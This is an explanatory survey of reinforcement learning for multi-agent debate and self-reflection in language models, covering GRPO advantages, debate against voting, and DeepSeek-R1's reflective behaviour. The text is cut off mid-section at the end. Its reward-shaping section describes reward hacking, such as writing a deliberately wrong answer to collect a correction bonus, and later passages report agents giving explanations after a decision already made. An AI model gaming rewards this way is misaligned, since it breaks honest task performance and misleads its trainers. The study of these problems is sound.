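# Reinforcement learning for multi-agent debate and self-reflection in language models

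## What are debate and self-reflection in language models, and how does reinforcement learning shape them?

In multi-agent debate, several language model instances answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. In self-reflection, a single model examines its own reasoning or answer and may revise it. This is called self-correction when the revision turns a wrong answer into a right one. A suitable prompt can produce either behaviour in an ordinary model. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for the text it produces, can make the behaviour more frequent and perhaps more useful. Some researchers reward only correct final answers and see what behaviour follows, while others reward correction, criticism or persuasion directly. Both approaches should be judged by whether the trained behaviour makes answers more accurate,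 for a group of agents and for one model working alone.

### One question, three agents

Courtney reports that 48 people attended a concert. Kelly correctly replies that this figure overstates the attendance by 20 percent. The true number x satisfies 1.2x = 48, so 40 people came. An easy mistake is to subtract 20 percent from 48, which gives 38.4.

Suppose three agents, all copies of one language model, receive this question. (The run is invented, but the question is a real test item.) In the first round, each agent answers alone. Agent A sets up the equation and gets 40, while agents B and C take a fifth off 48 and get 38.4. In the second round, each agent reads the other two answers and writes a new one. B tries A's equation, finds that 38.4 plus 20 percent is 46.08, not 48, and changes its answer to 40. It also asks C to account for the missing two people. B's change is justified because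 B can identify the error in its old answer. A sees that the other two agents disagree with it and switches to 38.4 without redoing the sum. This unjustified change is an example of conformity, which means adopting the peers' answer because they hold it, regardless of the quality of their reasons. C repeats 38.4, so the group again has one right answer and two wrong ones.

Real transcripts contain similar turns. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the concert question to two copies of ChatGPT. One copy started with 40, wrote that the other's solution was incorrect, and then computed 48 × 0.8 = 38.4 anyway. By the third round both had rounded to 38. Debate worked better on a question about hotel laundry. One agent had counted 9 items per room, or 720 for 80 rooms. After reading a peer's count of 15, it rewrote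 its list and reached the correct total of 1,200. The transcript doesn't show whether the agent checked the count or copied it, and a program that only compares final answers with an answer key would score both the same.

Models still change their answers without justification, as they did in 2023. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with awkwardly large numbers, the small model Ministral-3-8B abandoned a correct answer 70 percent of the time after reading its peers' reasoning.

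A single model can make B's correction on its own. It writes 38.4, adds 20 percent as a test, gets 46.08 instead of 48, rereads the problem and solves 1.2x = 48. Sometimes a second prompt asks for this check. When Du and colleagues tried that as a baseline, accuracy rose from 67.0 to 72.1 percent on arithmetic expressions but fell from 77.0 to 75.0 percent on word problems. Each test had only a hundred problems and error margins above four points, so neither change is strong evidence that the check helps or hurts. In other cases, the model checks its work within one long response, before giving the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes a solution in which the model stops in the middle of the algebra, writes "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek had skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions for the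 model that wrote this solution.

### Two senses of debate

The older sense of "debate" comes from AI safety. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted people to be able to supervise systems whose answers they could not check unaided. They proposed a game:

1. Two debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
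4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case.

In their example, two debaters advise a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge has to consider only the line of argument that the debaters thought strongest, not everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali. Irving and colleagues supported this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to fast computations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE (roughly, whatever a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes) by watching perfect debaters. The same judge checking a lone answer could settle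 only problems in the class NP, which most theorists believe to be much smaller. For human judges and real models, the proposal rests on a claim that Irving and colleagues left to experiment, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They meant the debaters to learn by self-play, as the program AlphaZero learned Go. Researchers have often tested the separate question of whether training debaters for a judge's approval leads judges to the truth.

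Du and colleagues gave the word its second sense. Their procedure has no judge and no assigned sides. Copies of a model answer independently, each copy receives the others' answers in its prompt with a request for an updated response, and the exchange repeats. Most of their experiments used three agents and two rounds. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, write the procedure as a formula:

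oᵢ(t) = D(q; answers from round t − 1)

Here q is the question, D is the debate prompt applied to the model, and oᵢ(t) is agent i's response in round t. After the last round, the agents' answers go to a vote.

In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) call the 2023 kind of debate deliberative and the 2018 kind adversarial. The distinction is useful because the two kinds create opposite incentives. A deliberative agent is supposed to give way to a better argument, whereas a debater that switches answers in the game of Irving and colleagues has conceded.

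The main alternative to deliberative debate is a majority vote alone, which returns the most common of several independent answers without the agents reading each other's answers or revising their own. On the concert question, the vote returns 38.4 after the first round, the same answer the debate reaches after the second. Du and colleagues reported that debate scored 85.0 percent on word problems, against 81.0 for a majority vote, and 81.8 against 69.0 on arithmetic expressions. However, three agents that each answer and then revise once produce six responses, so a comparison at matched compute should use a majority vote over six answers. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) later found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that untrained debate often did worse than a vote on the agents' initial answers.

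### From a score to a changed model

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a rule for choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word). Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe the state as the prompt and the text so far, and the action as the choice of the next token.

1. The trainer picks a prompt, such as the concert question.
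2. The model writes several responses. It draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the responses differ.
3. A reward function gives each response a number.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with a baseline. The difference, often rescaled, is the advantage.
5. An update to the model's weights makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely, and those of responses with a negative advantage less likely.

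The next step uses fresh responses from the changed model. When a program supplies the reward by checking the final answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Mathematics suits it because answers are easy to check. *DAPO* (2025), which presents an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, rewrote problems to make checking easier. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new version asks for the integer a + b + c.

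Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in example transcripts that people have written or selected. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula, in which a coefficient sets how strongly training raises or lowers each token's probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is always 1 and the text comes from a fixed collection. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text itself, and the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative. Fine-tuning on debate transcripts teaches a model to write things that look like challenges and concessions, including bad concessions if the collection contains them. Under reinforcement learning, the model produces its own concessions, and the reward distinguishes those that ended well from those that did not.

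Fresh samples also matter by themselves. *DeepSeekMath* compares training a model on its own correct solutions sampled from the current version with training it on those sampled from the initial version. Both worked about equally well early on, but the current version's solutions worked clearly better later, once the model had diverged from its initial version.

### GRPO with numbers

*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm on which *DeepSeek-R1*, Liu and colleagues and Pulici and colleagues all build. Its baseline is the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. For response i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

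Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight responses to the concert question and two of them give the correct answer, 40. Correct responses get +1 and wrong ones −1, the scheme Liu and colleagues use. The mean reward is (2 − 6)/8 = −0.5. The two correct responses are 1.5 above the mean and the six wrong ones are 0.5 below it, so the variance is (2 × 2.25 + 6 × 0.25)/8 = 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each correct response therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If six were correct and two wrong, the advantages would be about +0.58 and −1.73, so the rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value in both cases. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

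Every token in a response receives the advantage of the whole response. If one of the two correct responses began with 38.4, then checked and corrected it, the initial error, the check and the correction all get +1.73. A reward based only on the final answer can therefore make self-checking more common. It also reinforces irrelevant phrases in correct responses, but such phrases appear in incorrect responses too, so the effects should roughly cancel over many samples.

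To keep the model from changing too much in one update, GRPO compares a token's new probability with its old one and gives no further credit once the ratio leaves a narrow band. With the common setting of 20 percent, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 gets no further credit for rising past 0.012. *DAPO* found this too tight for rare tokens and raised the upper limit to 28 percent.

If all eight responses are wrong, every reward is −1, the mean is −1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The model also learns nothing when all eight are correct. A question that the model gets right one time in twenty produces an all-wrong group of eight about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). *DAPO* discards groups that are all wrong or all correct and draws new prompts until the batch is full, which raised its score on a competition test from 42 to 50 percent. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025)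 notes that the hardest questions therefore tend to drop out, and training settles on those of medium difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the DAPO recipe but increases the advantage of the rare correct responses to hard questions.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO is based on, takes its baseline from a value network, a second model that learns to predict the final reward from a partial response. The value network is usually about as large as the policy. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this prediction is especially hard when a response may later contradict its own beginning.

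Choosing a baseline is harder when agents have different roles. Suppose a solver is right a quarter of the time and a critic is right three quarters of the time because it sees the solver's work. If the baseline is their shared average reward, the solver's responses are scored lower just because they came from the solver. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to normalise each agent's advantages with that agent's own rewards.

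### Where a reward can act

Any number can serve as the reward in the formula, so most of the design work is choosing what to reward. In the concert run, five choices of reward score the same exchange differently.

- A reward on the final answer pays B, which finished on 40, and penalises A and C.
- If the reward depends on the change between two answers, B gains for going from wrong to right and A loses for the reverse. C, wrong both times, changes nothing.
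- A reward for the effect on peers can credit A's first response, because B used its equation, even though A itself finished wrong. Pulici and colleagues use a relative of this idea and subtract the average accuracy of the earlier answers from a critic's reward, so that a critic gains most where the others failed.
- The form of the text can earn a reward whatever the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* pays for placing the reasoning between designated tags; a debate version might pay for quoting a peer's step before disputing it.
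- In adversarial debate the judge's verdict is the reward. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is an example.

Reward shaping means adding terms to the outcome reward to encourage a chosen behaviour. Each added term also creates an opportunity for reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task better. For instance, if a model earns a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one, it can get the bonus by writing a wrong answer first and then correcting it.

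### The benchmarks

Four sets of mathematics problems recur in the experiments.

- GSM8K contains grade-school word problems with numerical answers, the concert question among them.
- MATH500 is a selection of 500 competition-level problems from the larger MATH benchmark.
- AMC refers to problems from the American Mathematics Competitions for school students, usually those of 2023.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is the harder next stage, with 30 problems a year and integer answers.

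One AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the score from a single run is weak evidence. Liu and colleagues draw 32 responses per problem and report average and majority-vote accuracy. Scores also depend heavily on the model. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training that raised DeepSeek's large model from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Pulici and colleagues set out to improve started at 23.0 percent. Liu and colleagues also train small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so these tests leave room for improvement.

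## Why does debate between untrained models often do no better than a vote?

A majority vote can be right more often than any of the agents casting it. Suppose five agents answer a question with two options. Each is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is correct when three, four or five of them are right, which has probability

10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

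A majority vote among 25 such agents is right 85 percent of the time. We can credit the discussion in a five-agent debate only if the debate beats the 68 percent accuracy of a five-agent vote, not just the 60 percent accuracy of a single agent.

When there are more than two options, the correct answer can win a vote without majority support. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that if the correct answer is the most likely one, the chance that a vote picks it approaches certainty as the number of independent agents grows. But a vote also amplifies a tendency to be wrong. If each of five independent agents is right only 40 percent of the time on a two-option question, the majority is right 32 percent of the time.

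### How shared mistakes shrink the group

Copies of one model are rarely independent. In the concert run, B and C made the same mistake and outvoted A. Liu and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of agents:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers, from 0 for independent agents to 1 for agents that always agree. With N = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the group is equivalent to 5/3 (about 1.7) independent agents. A hundred agents with the same correlation are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can't raise this above 2.

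If five agents are each right 60 percent of the time and always answer independently, the majority is right 68 percent of the time. If they instead all give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the other half, the correlation between them is 0.5 and the majority is right 64 percent of the time.

Debate tends to raise ρ, because the agents read the same text before they answer again. Suppose a debate lifts every agent from 60 to 65 percent accuracy but leaves all five in complete agreement. Their vote is now also right 65 percent of the time, which is three points lower than a vote before the debate would have scored, even though every agent improved.

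### Five answers against fifteen

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, including tests of arithmetic, medicine and common sense. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, a vote on the first answers averaged 76.9 percent. The best of nine debate set-ups averaged 73.8 percent. In that set-up, every agent read all the others' answers in each of two rounds, so each question took 15 responses instead of five. Longer debates did worse, averaging 71.1 percent after three rounds and 70.5 after five. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the vote averaged 72.4 percent and the best debate 69.9. The vote and the best debate both beat a single agent, which averaged 72.1 percent with Qwen and 62.0 with Llama.

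The Qwen result depends heavily on one benchmark. On 100 arithmetic expressions, the vote scored 99 percent and the best debate set-up 76. Without arithmetic, that set-up averages 73.4 percent and the vote 73.2. With Llama, the vote still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded. Debate also did slightly better than the vote on 272 medical questions when Choi and colleagues gave the agents different personas, such as doctor and psychologist. It scored 84.2 percent against 82.4, a difference of five questions. Overall, debate seldom beat a vote that used a third as much computation or less, though these results don't show that debate generally does harm.

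### Why peers' answers cancel out on average

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of how agents update their beliefs. An agent holds a weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution defined by the weights, then draws an answer using those probabilities.) After each round, the agent increases each answer's weight by the number of agents, including itself, that gave that answer.

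Suppose each of five agents starts with weight 6 on the correct answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. If four of them answer correctly, every agent's weights become 10 and 5, and its belief in the correct answer rises to 0.67. If only one does, the weights become 7 and 8, and the belief falls to 0.47. On average, three answer correctly, which gives weights of 9 and 6 and leaves the belief at 0.6.

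Choi and colleagues prove that, in their model, each agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round always equals its current value. A particular debate can still raise or lower that belief, but over many questions the gains and losses cancel out.

Voting after the debate is no more accurate than voting before it. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3 percent of the time, and a vote after one round of debate is right 67.5 percent. Accuracy falls slightly because all five agents have read the same answers and moved in the same direction, whether or not it was the right one.

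The proof assumes that the agents whose answers an agent reads have, on average, the same belief in the correct answer as it does. This holds for identical agents that all read one another, which fairly describes the usual debate between copies of one language model. It does not hold for a team of unequal agents, where the theoretical model predicts that belief in the correct answer will rise towards the group's level in weaker agents and fall towards it in stronger ones. The assumption does hold for an agent that rereads only its own last answer, so the theoretical model also predicts no average gain from repeated self-revision.

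The assumption about reading is much less realistic. The agents in the model count answers and ignore arguments, so a correct derivation has no more influence than a confident mistake. Real agents clearly respond to reasoning as well. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested what influences an agent by deleting parts of its peers' messages. With Qwen3.5-9B, the peers' bare answers raised the log-odds of adopting a peer's answer by 0.59, multiplying the odds by about 1.8. The peers' reasoning without the final answer raised the log-odds by 1.31, multiplying the odds by about 3.7.

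Arguments help only if good ones persuade more often than bad ones. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents from round to round and found it nearly flat, as the model predicts. But a flat average could also come from agents that are persuaded by arguments, but by good ones no more often than bad ones.

Debate improves greatly when its rules favour correct answers. Choi and colleagues tested a variant in which any agent that had given the correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Over five rounds, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 70.8 to 82.9 percent, well above the vote. The rule needs the answer key, so nobody could use it in practice. A version that doesn't need the key had agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. It reached about 76 percent over two rounds, better than ordinary debate but still slightly below the vote.

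### What an agent's own critique adds

Liu and colleagues extend the model by letting an agent judge what it reads. Its weights now change according to

α(new) = α(old) + β + w·c

The vector c counts the agents that gave each answer, and w sets how strongly those counts influence the agent. The new term β is the weight that the agent adds after its own private critique of the debate. The critique's advantage, δ, is the weight that β is expected to put on the correct answer, minus the weight it would put there if it merely repeated the agent's current belief. Under the same condition as before, Liu and colleagues prove that

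expected gain in belief = δ / (‖α‖ + C)

where ‖α‖ is the total weight the agent already holds and C is the total weight that the peers' answers and the critique add in a round.

Suppose an agent has a total weight of 10, split evenly between a correct and a wrong answer, so its belief in the correct answer is 0.50. Five peer answers add 5 units of weight and a critique adds 5 more, so C = 10. A critique with no insight would put 2.5 of its units on the correct answer, but this one puts 3.5 there, so δ = 1. The peer answers add 2.5 units to the correct answer on average, which brings it to 5 + 3.5 + 2.5 = 11 units out of 20, a belief of 0.55. The formula gives the same gain, 1/(10 + 10) = 0.05.

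In the next round the agent already holds 20 units, so the same advantage adds only 1/(20 + 10) = 0.033.

| Round | Weight held before the round | Expected gain | Expected belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.033 | 0.583 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.025 | 0.608 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.020 | 0.628 |

Ten rounds raise the belief to about 0.70, with a quarter of the total gain coming from the first round. Even this estimate is generous because it assumes δ stays at 1, while δ compares the critique with a belief that keeps rising. To keep δ at 1 in round two, 3.75 of the critique's 5 units must go to the correct answer. If only 3.5 do, as before, δ drops to 0.75 and the round's gain to 0.025.

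Voting also becomes less useful as the rounds go on. The agents read increasingly similar text, so their answers become more correlated and the effective size of the group shrinks. At some point, the vote loses more accuracy from this correlation than it gains from the individual agents' improvement. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on the AMC and AIME problems rose in the early rounds and then declined, in models with and without debate training.

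Training therefore has to raise δ, so that what an agent reads moves it towards the correct answer more often than its existing belief would. Extra rounds are a poor substitute, and a reward for agreement would raise the correlation without changing δ. Ordinary training on correct answers also seems insufficient. After such training with DAPO, Qwen2.5-3B scored 32.8 percent with a vote and 33.6 percent after one round of debate, while Qwen3-4B went from 52.8 to 52.9 and Qwen3-8B fell from 54.2 to 53.6. Liu and colleagues therefore train each model on disagreements among its own answers.

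### How untrained agents change their minds

Batra and colleagues used a control they call reflection to separate the effect of seeing other agents' responses from the effect of extra attempts. Three copies of a model answered the same questions over the same number of rounds as in debate, but each copy saw only its own previous response. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety, 1,700 of which had a reference answer.

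After three rounds, debate was 1.2 points more accurate than a vote on the first answers for Qwen and Gemma. Llama's gain of 0.5 points was within the margin of error. Even these small gains overstate the benefit of debate, because debate used twelve responses and the vote used three. Compared with reflection, which also used twelve, debate improved Llama's accuracy but had no clear effect on Qwen's or Gemma's.

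Debate had a clearer effect on agreement. All three agents settled on the same wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. Groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer 73 to 83 percent of the time. In longer runs of twelve rounds, on questions where the agents had at first disagreed, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three reflecting agents. By the formula above, the debating agents' correlation was at least 0.9, so their agreement was little more informative than one agent's answer.

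Batra and colleagues also looked at when an agent changes its mind. They took responses in which an agent had switched answers, cut them off before any reasoning, and forced a choice. In debate, the forced choice already matched the new answer in 65.4 percent of cases for Qwen, 52.4 for Llama and 48.5 for Gemma. Under reflection, the figures were 22.3, 35.4 and 12.6 percent. So in about half of the debate cases or more, the explanation came after the decision. A model could weigh an argument while reading it, so this doesn't prove conformity. Still, a careful-looking recheck in a transcript is weak evidence that the recheck caused the change. Training that only makes the written critique look better might not change the decision.

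Agents are also influenced by who appears to have written a message. When Batra and colleagues swapped the labels so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own previous response, the log-odds moved towards that text by 0.75 to 1.30, depending on the model. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. A model in which agents only count answers can't account for this influence, which is unrelated to whether the text is correct.

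Debate looks better in some other data. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, sorted debates by whether the majority was right before and after three rounds. A collapse turns a correct majority into a wrong one, and a correction does the opposite. In one set of 200 questions, six collapses and five corrections moved accuracy only from 76.0 to 75.5 percent. Across 6,525 debates between copies of small open models, however, corrections outnumbered collapses by 804 to 251, a net gain of 8.5 points over the initial majority and far more than Choi and colleagues or Batra and colleagues found.

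Ties probably account for much of it. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so three agents can easily give three different answers. Li and colleagues broke such ties alphabetically. A debate could then be credited with a correction just for getting the agents to agree on an answer that one of them already had.

A follow-up experiment by Li and colleagues supports this reading. They compared debate with private revision, in which each agent received the debate prompt with only its own previous response. They started both from the same first answers and recorded ties as undecided. Across 12 settings, private revision was 1.44 to 4.81 points less accurate than debate when ties counted as wrong. When ties were scored at their expected value instead, the difference ranged from 1.62 points in favour of debate to 0.38 in favour of private revision. So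 the peers helped mostly by settling ties, and a larger vote would also settle many of them.

The same study shows why how often models revise their answers is a poor measure of a debate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, 70.5 and 72.6 percent, but debate destroyed 2.15 percent of Sonnet's correct majorities and 8.46 percent of Llama's, which in the terms of Liu and colleagues is a difference in δ.

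The remaining objection is that debate uses far more tokens than a vote. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) recorded the tokens that each method used with Qwen3-8B. On four sets of mathematics problems, debate averaged 65.3 percent accuracy with 33,500 tokens per problem, while a majority vote averaged 65.2 percent with 4,500. A vote over 16 answers from one model averaged 66.6 percent with 23,700 tokens. On four question-answering sets, the majority vote averaged 68.2 percent and debate 65.5 percent, and the vote used about an eighth as many tokens.

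Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to agents in the minority conforming to the majority. They leave the language model unchanged and use reinforcement learning to train two small controllers, one that decides whose answers each agent reads and another that sets how randomly each agent samples its text. This raised the average score to 72.3 percent in mathematics and 73.7 percent in question answering, with less than a third of the tokens that ordinary debate used. Removing the choice of whose answers to read generally lowered scores the most, so at least some of debate's weakness comes from having every agent read every other agent's answers.

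### Where communication does help

Two studies from September 2026 found large gains from communication without updating any model's weights. Both depart from standard debate in ways that the theory suggests should affect performance.

In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) built a team from o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The team used 15 AIME problems to learn how to organise its discussions. After each attempt, o3-mini read the transcripts and proposed changes to the roles, the phases of discussion and which model reads what. Pappu and colleagues kept up to ten strategies that worked well together, written as text and left unchanged for all later tests. On a new problem, the team runs every strategy, and o3-mini then picks the best-supported solution.

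Across five sets of mathematics and physics problems, the team averaged 66.7 percent, compared with 52.7 percent for ordinary debate among the same three models and 47.3 percent for a vote. In the most demanding single-model comparison, o3-mini played every role in every strategy, with about the same total computation, and scored 58.7 percent. Choosing the best of the three models' separate answers to each problem in hindsight would have given 59.0 percent, so the team could find answers that none of its members had found alone. On one competition problem that all three models initially got wrong, o3-mini had the right method but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude checked the correction.

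When three copies of o3-mini used the same strategies, they averaged 56.0 percent, slightly less than o3-mini working alone. The eight-point lead over solo work therefore seems to depend on having different models, a case in which the assumption of identical agents doesn't hold.

The advantage also depended on the subject. On three tests of knowledge and logic, a second team averaged 72.8 percent, compared with 72.1 percent for the solo version with the same computation. The team's discussions produced at least one correct solution for 87.9 percent of these problems, but its judge often failed to choose it. Pappu and colleagues showed ten outside models pairs of solutions, one correct and one wrong, and measured how often they picked the correct one. Across eight benchmarks, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the team's improvement over its best member. Eight benchmarks is a small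 sample, but the pattern fits the critique model, in which an agent can move towards a correct argument only if it can tell that the argument is correct.

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents an environment that supplies this judgement. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and a player finds out at once whether it has cleared a level. Several copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the same game and shared their findings, failures and evidence in a common log. Newer models succeed easily on these games, so Park and colleagues chose a model that still had room to improve.

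The baseline here is the best result from any of several independent agents, since a successful game needs no vote. Three communicating agents solved 4.6 percent of games, while three independent agents solved 1.4 percent. Matching the communicating team took 13 independent agents, or 4.3 times as many. Five communicating agents solved 8.0 percent, while five independent agents solved 2.2 percent, and matching that team took 33 independent agents, or 6.6 times as many. The teams used nearly twice the tokens of an equal number of independent agents, but matching their results with independent agents took 3.8 to 4.9 times the teams' tokens.

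The gains came from only a few of the 25 games. In one of them, 64 solo attempts all failed, while teams of five succeeded 65 percent of the time. Communication also needed a large allowance of moves to help. When Park and colleagues split one agent's allowance among five agents on two of the games, the team did worse than a single agent with the whole allowance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where the feedback may not reliably show which partial solution is better, two communicating agents did no better than two independent attempts.

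## Does self-questioning appear when only correct answers are rewarded?

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had learned to question its own work without being rewarded for doing so. The company trained the model with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting tags around its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the number of reflective words in the model's responses, based on a list of ten that included "wait", "mistake" and "verify", rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000 of 10,400. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and presented it as a strategy that the model had found for itself.

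The count is hard to interpret. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, at about the same time as the late rise in "wait". Longer responses also contain more of every word. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared R1-Zero with its base model. The average correct response grew from 621 characters to 4,965, and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206. Both increases are about eightfold. If DeepSeek counted raw occurrences, reflective words may make up no larger a share of the text than before.

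### How a reward for answers can strengthen a habit

A reward that depends only on the final answer can still make checking more common. Suppose a model's first answer to a problem is right 30 percent of the time. In a fifth of its responses the model then checks that answer, and the check raises the accuracy of those responses to 60 percent. Overall accuracy is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. With rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.48. In a large GRPO group, the responses that share a habit have

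average advantage = (accuracy with the habit − overall accuracy) / standard deviation

This gives (0.60 − 0.36)/0.48 = +0.5 for responses with a check and (0.30 − 0.36)/0.48 = −0.125 for those without one. Training therefore makes the model more likely to begin a check.

If checking left accuracy at 30 percent, both averages would be zero. But the same weights produce every response, so a model that learns to write "let me check" on problems where this helps may also write it on problems where it changes nothing.

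A model also has to check its work occasionally before a reward can strengthen the habit. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each question. If a model checks its work in one of every thousand responses, over 98 percent of these groups will contain no check for the reward to strengthen.

GRPO can lengthen responses for reasons unrelated to better reasoning. The original algorithm divides each response's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the response. If two wrong answers to the concert question each have an advantage of −0.58, but one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, each token of the short answer gets −0.0058 and each token of the long one gets −0.00058. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote much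 shorter wrong answers and reasoned about as well. Some of the extra text that looks like reflection may therefore be a side effect of the algorithm. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in all five open-source versions of PPO they examined.

### What the base model already does

DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, reflects on its answers before any reinforcement learning. In their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues gave it 500 problems from MATH and searched its responses for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again". They left out "wait" because it produced too many false matches, and they used GPT-4o-mini to confirm each case. The base model reflected fairly often, and in one response about Pascal's triangle it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, so training seems to have amplified an existing behavior.

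Models that lack the habit of self-questioning gain much less from the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the problems and Llama about 30 percent.

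Before training, Qwen already checked results and abandoned failing approaches far more often than Llama. To test whether this explained the gap, Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama before reinforcement learning by briefly fine-tuning it on example solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that included checking and backtracking. Llama then matched Qwen. It did equally well when the examples showed these behaviours but reached wrong answers. Priming with empty reasoning, or with placeholder tokens of the same length, left it at 30 to 35 percent. Extra room to write was therefore not enough, and the example solutions did not have to be correct.

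A second experiment makes it less likely that Llama simply lacked mathematical knowledge. Gandhi and colleagues continued pretraining two versions of Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text. The text for the first version contained a lot of checking and backtracking, while the text for the second contained little of either. After reinforcement learning, the first version performed about as well as Qwen, while the second improved only a little.

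Qwen's later behaviour makes reflection harder to measure by its wording. Early in training, it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it tried one combination after another without comment until one worked. A count of reflective phrases would then fall, although the model was still testing its answers.

### A debate inside one response

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these habits are closer to a debate than to one methodical voice, with the model simulating several perspectives that question and correct one another within a single response. Their evidence comes from a comparison of reasoning traces, an intervention inside a model, and controlled training runs.

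For the comparison, they collected traces on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, and QwQ-32B with the chat version of Qwen-2.5-32B, on which QwQ is also based. Gemini-2.5-Pro counted four conversational behaviours in each trace:

- question-answering, where the trace poses a question and later answers it;
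- perspective shifts, where it moves to a different idea or approach;
- conflicts of perspectives, with phrases such as "Wait, that can't be right";
- reconciliation, where it combines competing views.

A human rater annotated a sample. The intraclass correlation in the table measures how well the human's counts agreed with Gemini's, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Longer traces have more room for every behaviour, so Kim and colleagues estimated the differences with a regression:

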